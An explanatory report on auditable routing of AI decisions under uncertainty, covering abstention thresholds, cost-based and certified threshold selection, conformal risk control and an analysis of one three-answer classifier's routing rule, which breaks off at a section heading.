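# Auditable routing of AI decisions under uncertainty: recorded thresholds, replayable decisions and external review

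## What does it mean for an AI system to answer "undetermined", and what would a reviewer ask about it?

Some AI decision systems can answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which means that the evidence supports neither yes nor no. A routing rule then determines whether the system acts, defers the case to a person or to a search for more evidence, or refuses. Auditable routing means recording the rule and what the system did with each case, and giving an outsider enough material to check whether the system followed the rule. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) names content moderation, approvals, compliance review and financial triage as possible uses.

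Suppose a lender's model reads a loan application and gives the answer "yes, this applicant will repay" a score of 0.72. The lender approves at 0.80 or above and refuses below 0.40, so this application goes to a loan officer. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gives the usual reason for sending borderline applications to a person, which is that human review lowers the risk of unjustly denying people with unusual profiles.

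Three people now ask why the system sent the application to review, and none of them can find the answer in the number 0.72. The applicant wants to know what kept the system from deciding and whether another document would help. An internal auditor wants to know whether the system applied the rule that the lender's risk committee had approved. A regulator wants to know whether the lender sends some groups of people to review more often than others, and whether it has good reason to.

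### From score to route

The input is the application and its credit data. The model uses this input to compute a score, a number between 0 and 1 for a possible answer. The routing rule compares the score with the operating thresholds, here 0.80 and 0.40, and produces a route. The rule includes these thresholds, the order of the checks, what happens at exactly 0.80, and what the system does when a score is missing. The outcome comes much later, when the borrower repays or defaults.

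The answer "undetermined" and the route "defer" can each occur without the other. A model may have learned "undetermined" as a third label, or the rule may assign it when neither yes nor no scores high enough, as at the lender. Either way, somebody still has to decide what happens next. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 hospital cases and return yes, no or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts. They count a correct "indeterminate" as a success, because the question sometimes cannot be settled from the records.

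They also tried a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a human. Averaged over many reliability targets, it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for a rule based only on each system's stated confidence, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right about half the time and yes and no verdicts about three quarters of the time, so an indeterminate verdict was a useful sign of a likely error. Their remaining objection is to the rule's design, which works only while indeterminate verdicts stay unreliable and includes no way to detect a change.

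Coverage and selective risk describe how a routing rule performs overall. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications in a month, approves 600, refuses 150 and defers 250. Its coverage, the share that the system decides by itself, is 75%. If 45 of those 750 decisions are wrong, its selective risk is 45/750, or 6%. The lender can count only some of these errors, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Raising the approval threshold to 0.90 moves some approvals to the loan officer, which lowers coverage. The error rate should also fall, provided that high scores mark the safer loans. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a plot of the error rate against the share of rejected cases (those the system defers) as a common way to show this trade-off.

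How much a system gains from deferring depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the READY study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy unaided, 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a 76% reliability requirement for machine and reviewers together, Sonnet 5 needed human review on 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. The study measured the models' accuracies but assumed a 90% success rate for the reviewers.

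Calibration is a separate property: agreement between scores and frequencies. If the lender's model is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 applicants with a score near 0.72 repay. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts cases into bins of similar scores and averages the gap between score and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|

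Suppose 600 applicants have an average score of 0.90 and 87% of them repay, while another 400 have an average score of 0.70 and 60% repay. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each gap by its group's share of cases, is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058. Chandrasekaran reports an ECE of 0.0338 on validation data for a model that answers yes, no or undetermined. The average can be small even when the gap in one group of cases is large. Across the 16 systems in the hospital audit, the mean stated confidence for "no" verdicts was 89%, but only 66% of those verdicts were right.

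A threshold can work without calibrated scores because only the order of the scores matters. If every score and threshold were halved, each application would take the same route as before. Rabanser proves that recalibration cannot repair a bad ordering if it preserves the order of the scores. But the scores must match actual repayment rates if the lender tells an applicant that 0.72 means a 72% chance of repayment, or sets a threshold of 0.80 because it will tolerate a one-in-five risk of default on a single loan.

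### Four reasons to defer

The system can send an application with a score of 0.72 to the loan officer for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

A system may answer "undetermined" because the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a loan applicant's file may be complete but show a steady income and two recent missed payments, and people with such files repay about 72% of the time. Another payslip will change little. The system may also answer "undetermined" because the input is unlike its training data, as when the applicant lives on royalties and the data includes almost nobody who does. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. They need different detectors, because a model that has learned only how inputs relate to answers can flag ambiguity but generally has no information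 about how common an input is. Such a model could just as easily give the royalty earner a score of 0.95, and the application would be decided without being flagged.

Evidence may also be missing, for example two of the six bank statements that the lender requires. The applicant can easily fix this by sending them. The distinction between missing evidence and ambiguity is not perfectly sharp, since a fact that the lender collects from nobody, such as childcare costs, leaves every file a little ambiguous.

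Finally, a policy may require human review regardless of the score. If a lender sends every loan application above €50,000 to an officer, even one that scores 0.95 goes to the officer. If a large loan also scores below the 0.80 threshold, the order of the checks determines which reason the lender stores.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the hospital audit, splits "indeterminate" into two verdicts, lack of data and medical ambiguity. One of its questions is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, judged by a rise in creatinine, which healthy kidneys clear from the blood. If the record holds only one reading in that window and it shows no rise, the peak may have come later, so the right verdict is lack of data. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the thresholds for acute injury do not apply,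 however many readings there are, so the right verdict is medical ambiguity.

A reason to defer may also emerge only after the system has started work. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should decline to act, sorts eight kinds of trigger into those visible before the agent starts and those that emerge only as it uses its tools. In one example, a file's metadata give the version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025. At the lender, the system can see immediately that a loan is above the limit, but it can discover that a payslip contradicts the tax return only once it starts checking the documents.

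A system that stores one label for all of this discards the information the three reviewers need. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in an automated fact-checker. It examines 34 claims that the system labelled "not enough information" but human annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave a verdict on the other 18, but checking rules in the surrounding program overturned those verdicts.

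One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict field read "supported". A check found no supporting passage and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". The counts come from one small model and from claims that the developers already knew, so the proportions may not carry over to other systems, but the confusion between missing evidence and a system fault would. An applicant told "insufficient information" would look for documents that the lender already has, when the fault is in a validation rule.

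The solution is a reason code, a stored label for the branch of the routing rule that produced the route. How easily a system can supply one depends on how it is built. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that when a separate component filters cases before they reach the model, the reason the system declined is clear. When one model both predicts and declines, an outside observer can't separate the effects of the two functions.

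Finer labels introduce their own errors, though. In the READY results, systems were correct 54% of the time when they answered "lack of data" and 34% of the time when they answered "medically ambiguous". Experts find the verdicts hard too. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them. All 16 systems leaned towards answering. Each one's rate of giving a firm yes or no when it should have deferred was higher than its rate of deferring when a firm answer existed. So although a reason code reliably identifies the branch the program took, it doesn't show whether the evidence was in fact missing or ambiguous.

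### Where the idea comes from

In 1957, C. K. Chow derived an optimal rule for when a system should decline to answer. He returned to the subject in 1970, when Martin Hellman also published on it. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of one to a wrong answer and a fixed penalty to declining. The expected penalty is lowest if the system answers whenever the probability of the most likely answer exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for declining. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, and no lender knows them.

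In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalised the trade-off between coverage and selective risk under the name selective classification, and later work extended it to deep neural networks. Chow's fixed penalty for declining assumed that whoever receives the case does equally well on every case. Research on learning to defer, from about 2018, lets the choice depend on how well the human would do. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) states that what matters is the output of the whole system, and that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the next decision maker's loss is constant. A loan officer who judges salaried applicants well and royalty earners badly falls outside that special case, because the officer's expected loss depends on the applicant.

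### What a reviewer can ask

The applicant, the auditor and the regulator start from the same complaint, but between them they ask four basic questions, each needing its own evidence.

To establish which rule applied, the auditor needs the policy version, which identifies the exact routing rule in force when the system decided, and the text of that rule. If the lender raised its approval threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 on 1 March, an application with a score of 0.72 would have been approved on the last day of February but sent to review the next morning.

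A reviewer would ask whether the system followed the rule. Anyone with the stored score and the rule can redo the comparison without trusting the lender's account of it. The score of 0.72 lies between 0.40 and 0.80, so the route is "defer". This check doesn't show whether the model really computed 0.72 from this application.

The regulator would ask whether the record is complete, which no single decision record can show. If the lender received 1,000 applications and kept 990 records, all 990 may be flawless. To notice the missing ten, the regulator needs a count from another source, such as the log of the website where people apply.

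Chandrasekaran proposes five properties for an auditable decision system: a reviewer can identify the model version and threshold policy, rerun the evaluation, reconstruct the routing rule from stored thresholds, see how well calibrated the scores are, and read the policy separately from the model. These properties mostly help a reviewer determine which rule applied and whether the system followed it. None of them concerns missing records, and Chandrasekaran states that they do not guarantee correctness. They are a sensible design standard from a single author.

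To check whether the decision was right, the reviewer has to look beyond the lender's files, to repayments where they exist and to a second examination of cases where they don't. Even a correct answer may have been reached by a bad method. In the clinical benchmark, Chatrath and colleagues withdrew credit for correct verdicts reached by a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking of the systems changed.

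Deferral can be wrong in a way that the other checks miss. Rabanser shows experimentally that an operator can artificially lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its overall accuracy high. If the lender did this, the chosen applicants would be left waiting for the loan officer, even though the policy version would be correct, every threshold comparison would match the stored result, and no record would be missing.

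## Where do the thresholds for acting, deferring and refusing come from?

A lender can choose thresholds such as 0.80 and 0.40 in two ways. It can assign a cost to each kind of mistake and calculate the thresholds, or it can set a limit on the error rate and search past cases for a threshold that meets it. The calculation is simple algebra, though its inputs are often guesses. Most recent research is about the search, because it is easy to do it in a way that doesn't prove the error rate will stay within the limit.

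### Pricing the mistakes

Let p be the probability that action is warranted, which for the lender means that the applicant would repay. Acting when it is not warranted costs a, refusing when action was warranted costs r, and deferring costs d either way. The expected costs of the three routes are:

act: (1 − p) · a

refuse: p · r

defer: d

The expected loss from acting is no greater than that from deferring when (1 − p) · a ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d/a. The expected loss from refusing is no greater than that from deferring when p · r ≤ d, or p ≤ d/r. Cases between these two thresholds go to review.

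Suppose a bad loan costs the lender a = 100, turning away a good customer costs r = 20, and a loan officer's review costs 5. The system should then approve applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, refuse those at or below 5/20 = 0.25, and send the rest to the loan officer. For an applicant with a 72% chance of repaying, approval would cost 28 on average, refusal 14.40 and review 5. If review costs more than a · r/(a + r), here about 16.70, the system should stop deferring and use a single threshold of a/(a + r), or about 0.83.

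Chow's rule is the symmetric case, in which both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule's two thresholds as c and 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining.

A fixed d means that deferring a case to review carries the same loss whatever the truth is, which is wrong if reviewers make mistakes. Decision-theoretic rough sets, Yao's framework for sorting cases into accept, reject and defer, use a fuller table of losses in which the loss from deferring can depend on the truth. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies the framework to credit approval, with a loss of 100 for a default and 30 for rejecting a safe applicant.

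Reviewer errors can shift the thresholds substantially. Suppose the loan officer gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction. Deferring a bad applicant now costs 5 + 10 = 15 and deferring a good one costs 5 + 2 = 7. The approval threshold falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, but the refusal threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.54, because the officer might approve a weak application at great expense. A lender that assumes perfect reviewers will therefore defer many cases that would be cheaper to refuse.

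The thresholds also shift when costs change. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) treats the losses as varying over time and works out how the thresholds change with them. In the simple version, a backlog that raises the cost of review from 5 to 10 moves the thresholds from 0.95 and 0.25 to 0.90 and 0.50, even though the applicants and the model are the same.

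### Working backwards from the thresholds

An auditor can use the same algebra to recover the costs from the thresholds, as *Decision-theoretic rough sets-based three-way approximations of interval-valued fuzzy sets* (2014) also describes. The lender's approval threshold of 0.80 means that d/a = 0.20, and its refusal threshold of 0.40 means that d/r = 0.40. So the lender is behaving as if a bad loan costs as much as five reviews and a lost customer as much as two and a half. If a review costs €40 in officer time, the implied loss on a bad loan is €200. That is hard to believe for a €10,000 loan, so the auditor has reason to ask the risk committee about it.

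Two thresholds determine only the ratios between the three costs, so the auditor needs one cost in euros to work out the other two. The inference also assumes that the scores are calibrated. If applicants who score 0.80 actually repay 96% of the time, the lender is really approving at p = 0.96, and the implied loss on a bad loan is 25 times the cost of a review, or €1,000. The committee may never have considered costs, in which case the auditor has found what the thresholds commit the lender to, which still matters, but not why anyone chose them.

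### Reading a threshold from a risk-coverage curve

Many organisations can't quantify the harm of a mistake but do know what error rate they would accept, or how many files their staff can review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rule for each situation. The first rule decides as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk, the error rate among decided cases, within a set limit. The second makes as few errors as possible at a fixed coverage, the share of cases decided. An operator can find the operating point for either rule on a risk-coverage curve.

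To draw the curve, the lender sorts past cases with known outcomes by score, highest first, then works down the list and records the coverage and selective risk at each point. Suppose the system can approve applications but not refuse them, and sends the rest to an officer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the lender has 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. These include only applicants who were approved, a limitation the example ignores.

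| Approval threshold | Approved | Of these, wrong | Selective risk | Upper limit, one threshold tested | Upper limit, five tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.85 | 450 | 10 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.75 | 700 | 49 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% |

If the lender tolerates errors in 5% of approvals, the curve gives a threshold of 0.80, with coverage of 60%. If officers can handle 550 of every 1,000 files, the curve gives a threshold of 0.85.

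A lender can keep its average error rate under a 5% ceiling and still lose money on the last loans it approves. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 150 approvals, of which 20 (13%) are wrong. At the costs used above, those 20 bad loans cost 2,000, while the 150 avoided reviews save only 750. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 is worthwhile because it adds only six bad loans, which cost 600, less than the avoided reviews save. These results agree with the cost formula's threshold of 0.95 once calibration is taken into account, because applicants who scored between 0.85 and 0.90 repaid 96% of the time.

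How good a trade-off the curve offers depends on how well the cases are ordered. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test pictures. With a perfect ordering, every error would come last, and the system could decide 92.92% of the pictures without a mistake. Rabanser splits the gap between a real curve and this ideal one into five sources of error, including cases that no model could settle and cases that the score ranks wrongly. A better score would reduce only some of the five.

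When a model's error rate exceeds the limit, some deferral is unavoidable however good the score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases, deferring a share q of the cases removes at most q of the errors. Keeping the error rate on the remaining cases within a limit α therefore requires μ − q ≤ α · (1 − q), so q must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from news text with an error of 24% must defer at least 15.6% of cases to reach a 10% limit. On one set of factual questions, where five smaller models averaged 80.4% error, the minimum for the same limit was 78.2%. An operator can calculate this minimum before collecting any calibration data, and sometimes it will be high enough to end the project.

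### How many checked cases a limit needs

Thirty errors in 600 approvals is an observed error rate of 5%, but the true rate could be higher, since another 600 approvals might have produced 38 errors. In this literature, a certificate is a statement that, with a stated confidence (usually 95%), the true error rate is below a limit.

An upper limit on the error rate is easiest to calculate when a check finds no errors. If the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − R)^n. Ruling out rates for which this chance is below 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% therefore requires 299 checked cases with no errors. Only cases that the system acts on count towards n, so at 75% coverage the lender would have to check about 400 applications to get 299.

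When there are errors, the standard upper limit on the error rate is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The fifth column of the table gives this bound for each threshold. At 0.80 it is 6.7%, so the lender can't certify a 5% ceiling. At 0.85 it is 3.7%, so the lender can, but 150 of every 1,000 approvals now go to an officer.

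The bound is a theorem that assumes the checked cases are independent draws from the same population as the future ones. Chatrath and colleagues add that the unit of counting must match the claim, so repeated runs on one case do not count as new cases, and several files from one customer or hospital must be treated as a cluster.

A routing rule can make few errors on test data and still fail to qualify for a certificate. In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a model that reads US company filings for signs of audit risk. Its routing rule either accepts a positive or negative finding automatically or sends the filing to a reviewer. On 310 test filings, the system handled 258 automatically (83.2%) and sent 52 to review. Five of the 258 automatic findings were wrong, a selective risk of 1.94%. Liu and Chen also required a finite-sample bound on wrongly accepted findings before they would issue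 a certificate. The bound failed, so they issued none.

That is unsurprising given the sample sizes. With five errors in 258 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 4.03%, about twice the observed rate. Liu and Chen had set aside 99 filings for calibrating uncertainty, and even with no errors in those 99, the limit would still have been 3.0%.

All five errors were among the 76 automatic positives, the findings that accuse a company of something. The error rate for these positives was 6.6%, with an upper limit of about 13.3%, while all 182 automatic negatives were correct. Each positive came with quoted evidence that had passed the system's own verifier. A reviewer who saw only the overall error rate of 1.94% would miss this difference, which is a reason to report certificates separately for each route.

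### Why trying many thresholds spoils the bound

The 95% confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson bound applies to one rule, fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Developers usually try many thresholds, and often several models, and then keep the best.

Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated rules whose true error rates are all just above the limit. Each has close to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The team would then deploy a rule certified as meeting a limit that it actually exceeds. Neighbouring thresholds on a single score share most of their cases, so testing several of them raises the chance of a false pass by less, but the team can't assume the increase is zero.

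The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of rules tried. The last column of the table applies it to five thresholds by testing each at 99% instead of 95%. The lender can still certify the 0.85 threshold, now with an upper limit of 4.4%.

Gogulapati's study had a more realistic number of rules: 315, from five ways of scoring the images, 21 thresholds each and three sizes of calibration set. Each rule therefore had to pass at a failure chance of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. To certify a 1% limit with no errors, one of 315 rules needs 871 cases, while a rule tested alone needs 299.

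The correction makes rules harder to certify when data are scarce. With 250 calibration images and a 5% limit, a rule had to accept at least 171 images without an error, or more if it made any. Two of the five scores did not meet this requirement, and Gogulapati recorded them as "not certified", with their error rate undefined instead of zero. With 1,000 calibration images, the best rule accepted 84.82% of the test images at an observed error of 2.05%. The arithmetic of the correction carries over to other settings, but the ranking of the scores may not, because these results come from one classifier trained once on one data set.

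### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this into a general method. For each candidate threshold, the developer uses the checked cases to test the hypothesis that its true risk is above the limit. For selective risk, the test is the exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. The developer keeps the thresholds for which the hypothesis is rejected after a correction for multiple testing. The theorem covers all of these thresholds at once, so the developer can use the same data to choose the one with the highest coverage without weakening the guarantee.

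Fixed-sequence testing is a permitted alternative to the Bonferroni correction, and it relies on stricter thresholds usually being safer. The developer fixes an order in advance, say from 0.95 downwards, tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. In the lender's table, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the search ends with 0.85. The 5% doesn't need to be divided among the thresholds because testing never continues past a failure.

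The search is most vulnerable at its first step. If the strictest threshold accepts only 40 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 7.2% even when none of them is an error, and the search fails there. Such studies therefore drop thresholds that accept too few cases. *Learn then Test* drops those that accept fewer than 25 in its experiments, and Kotte drops those that accept fewer than 20.

In recent medical work that uses the recipe, the number of choices grows quickly. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) certifies a separate threshold for each of several groups of questions put to medical language models. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tests 50 thresholds for deciding when a compressed model may handle a clinical case, so each threshold gets a fiftieth of the permitted chance of failure. That share falls to a hundredth when both classes of decision are certified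 jointly, and to a two-hundredth in one analysis where the developers also chose between two configurations. Leaving out any of these factors would have made the certificate look better but would also have made it invalid.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), keeps the expected loss on the next case below α. This expected loss is an average over both the calibration data the developer might have drawn and the next case. By contrast, Learn then Test bounds the error of the particular threshold deployed, with 95% confidence.

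For the lender, count a loss of 1 whenever the system approves a bad loan and 0 otherwise. With n calibration cases, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong approvals + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

At 0.75 the table shows 49 wrong approvals, and 50/1,001 is just under 5%, so conformal risk control allows 0.75, whereas Learn then Test stopped at 0.85. The system got 7% of its approvals wrong at 0.75, which is consistent with the 5% limit because conformal risk control limits bad approvals as a share of all applications, including the 300 that went to an officer.

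The gap between these rates can be much wider. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) used conformal risk control to decide which answers a language model should submit on hard mathematics problems, limiting wrong submissions to 6.5% of all problems. Under the tighter of two length budgets, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within the limit, submitting wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems. But it submitted correct answers on only 16.6%, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li define the two rates separately. An operator who reports "error controlled at 6.5%" without saying that the figure is a share of all problems would mislead almost every reader.

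The method can't be applied directly to selective risk, because its proof assumes a loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise or fall. If a system has approved ten applicants and one was bad, its selective risk is 10%, but a lower threshold that lets in ten more good applicants reduces it to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in the conformal risk control paper that, without this assumption about the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

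### The newest methods

Much of the work published in 2026 addresses this problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the one-way condition with a stability condition. The guarantee nearly holds if removing one calibration case hardly moves the threshold. For selective classification, the excess over the limit α is at most 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and K is the most places the threshold moves in the ranked list when any one case is left out. With 999 cases, a 5% limit and an average K of 3, the excess is at most 0.57 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also proves bounds on the excess over the limit.

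The average K is unknown, so Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee of its own. They also construct an exact counterexample to an earlier method, which scanned the calibration data and took the most permissive threshold that appeared to meet the target. The resulting error rate can exceed the target even with independent data.

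Their replacement starts from an anchor, a safe threshold certified on separate data with some margin. The margin is the share of cases accepted multiplied by the gap between the error limit and the error rate. An anchor that accepts half of all cases with 1% error, against a 5% limit, has a margin of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The search can then loosen the threshold past only a fixed number of further cases. With 999 calibration cases and that margin, their formula allows 20. The guarantee is sound, but the gain is small, and the method was conservative wherever the margin was thin in their tests on three question-answering benchmarks. Like conformal risk control, it bounds the average error over calibration samples, not the error of the particular threshold in use.

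A system can also meet any error limit by deferring nearly everything. To prevent this, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies three quantities together: selective risk below a limit, coverage above a floor, and a lower bound on the net value of the decisions after the cost of deferral. Yu and Liu split the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to fix the candidate thresholds, and one, used only once, to certify. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns "infeasible". The procedure clearly beat a standard method on one image benchmark but lost to a simpler method on another.

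None of these guarantees automatically holds when the population changes. Kotte applied thresholds certified on one data set to another on which the model's base error was above the limit, and 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. For the lender, a threshold certified on salaried applicants in a good year carries no guarantee once the applicants or the economy change.

### What to store to justify a threshold

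An outsider who finds "0.85" in a configuration file can't tell whether it came from a cost calculation, a certified search or habit, so the lender needs to keep a justification for the threshold with each policy version, separate from the record of any single case. The table continues the invented example.

| Item | Example entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | 1,000 past loans, how the lender sampled them, and a fingerprint of the file | Recount the errors and compare these borrowers with current applicants |
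| Dates | When the loans began, when the lender froze the candidates, when it opened the outcomes | Check that the candidates came before the outcomes |
| Candidates tried | Five thresholds, one model, no earlier test on these loans | Recalculate the correction |
| Bound | Wrong approvals at most 5% of approvals, 95% confidence across all five; 10 errors in 450, upper limit 4.4% | Redo the test with the right denominator |
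| Costs | Bad loan 100, lost customer 20, review 5, with the source of each estimate | Compare the implied thresholds with the real ones |
| Approver | The person or committee, with the date | Know whom to question |
| Reason for change | Raised from 0.80, where the upper limit was 7.5% | Tell a correction from a convenience |

This list is a design argument, and no experiment has tested whether reviewers catch more with it. Parts of it exist in practice. Gogulapati released the saved outputs and a script that recomputes the scores and checks the certificates. Chatrath and colleagues produce a "deployment profile" for each system that records the frozen rule, whether it qualified, the confidence level, the review burden, the cost and the assumptions.

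Their method includes a useful figure, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the rule would still qualify. The lender could store it and later compare it with its officers' actual accuracy. They also forbid adjusting a rule on the cases it has just failed. The developer records "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence" and must test any revised rule on fresh cases. The file should include those failures too, because a threshold that passed on the fourth attempt needs a stricter test than one that passed on the first.

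The list of candidates is the hardest entry to verify. A reviewer can recount errors from the data but can't tell from the final threshold whether there were experiments that nobody wrote down. The lender can make its list credible by filing it with someone outside the development team before anyone on the team sees the outcomes.

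## Can a model learn to answer "undetermined", and what did a test of one show?

The cost formula and the risk-coverage curve both use a model's score for "yes", and neither requires the model to have been trained on cases that the evidence leaves open. A developer can instead collect such cases, label them "undetermined" and train the model to recognise them. EvaluatorDPT, the model in Chandrasekaran's paper, is trained this way to give three answers, and Chandrasekaran presents it as auditable by outsiders.

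If the lender trains a model only on loans that ended in repayment or default, the training data includes no files where the evidence leaves the answer open. Nothing in training then pushes the score for such a file towards the middle, and it could come out at 0.95. A model also trained on these files, with "undetermined" as a third answer, can give both yes and no low scores, for example 0.06 for yes, 0.04 for no and 0.90 for undetermined.

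### How EvaluatorDPT works

EvaluatorDPT is built on BERT-base, a text encoder that Google released in 2018 and that is very small by current standards. It reads at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, and returns scores for YES, NO and TBD (undetermined) that add up to 1. The operator sets a threshold for each answer. These thresholds are separate from the model's weights, so the operator can require a higher score for YES during an audit period without retraining the model, provided that someone records the change. The design also has outputs for values and emotions that could influence the route, but Chandrasekaran makes no performance claims for them, and the emotion output was off during the test.

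Chandrasekaran's company, Simple Machine Mind, offers customers a BERT-base model that answers yes, no or TBD. Its product page, *Introducing Evaluator*, reports an F1 score of 82.4 in August 2025 from the company's own test. According to the page, the product does not store the data it processes, and enterprise customers can opt in to logging. This protects confidentiality, but customers who leave logging off need another way to keep decision records.

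Chandrasekaran names five auditability properties: traceability, replayability, threshold reconstructability, calibration observability and policy separability. The release supports them with per-class results, calibration data, threshold sweeps, an error audit and the commands for rerunning the evaluation. Policy separability is the easiest to accept, because the thresholds are separate from the weights. Threshold reconstructability is harder to accept, because programmers could implement the published rule in more than one way.

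### One set of thresholds, three routes

The rule in the paper amounts to this:

If at least one answer's score reaches that answer's threshold, return the answer with the highest score. Otherwise return TBD.

It doesn't require the highest-scoring answer to be the one that reached its threshold. Chandrasekaran doesn't discuss this gap, which the following invented numbers illustrate.

| | YES | NO | TBD |
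|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Score reaches threshold | no | yes | no |

Read literally, the rule returns YES. NO has reached its threshold, which satisfies the condition, and YES has the highest score, even though it is 0.30 short of its own threshold. If a programmer assumes that the top answer must pass its own threshold, the code returns TBD. If the programmer chooses only among the answers that pass, it returns NO. With the same stored scores and thresholds, the lender would approve the application, send it to a loan officer or refuse it, depending on how the programmer interpreted the rule.

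Chandrasekaran's text describes treating low-confidence YES or NO predictions as TBD, which supports TBD here, but an auditor who programs the printed formula would get YES.

The readings also differ on what the TBD threshold does, so lowering it could increase automation, reduce it or have no effect. Suppose YES and NO both need 0.90, TBD needs 0.50, and the scores are 0.45 for YES, 0.15 for NO and 0.40 for TBD. No answer passes, so the system defers. The operator then lowers the TBD threshold to 0.35, perhaps to defer more cases. On the literal reading, TBD now passes, which satisfies the condition, and the rule returns YES, the top answer. If the top answer must pass its own threshold, the TBD threshold has no effect, because a case with TBD on top ends as TBD whether it passes or not. If the system chooses among passing answers, lowering the TBD threshold can only add deferrals.

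When more than one answer passes its threshold, a tie-break is needed. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives a fully specified rule: divide each score by its threshold, take the answer with the highest ratio, and reject the case if no ratio reaches 1. In the table above, this gives NO, with a ratio of 1.17 against 0.67 for YES. The rule doesn't always choose the answer with the highest score. If the thresholds were 0.50 for YES and 0.30 for NO, scores of 0.60 for YES and 0.39 for NO would both pass, and the rule would choose NO because its ratio is 1.3 against 1.2 for YES.

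An operator can avoid the problem by giving all three answers the same threshold, so that the top answer passes whenever any answer does, or by setting every threshold above 0.5, so that only the top answer can pass. Unequal thresholds are still useful when wrong answers have unequal consequences or when the model's probabilities contain errors. Chow's rule is no longer optimal in the second case, so Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed separate thresholds for each class in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. An operator who needs unequal thresholds should store them with the executable rule and a few test cases like this one, including their expected routes.

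### What the training labels mean

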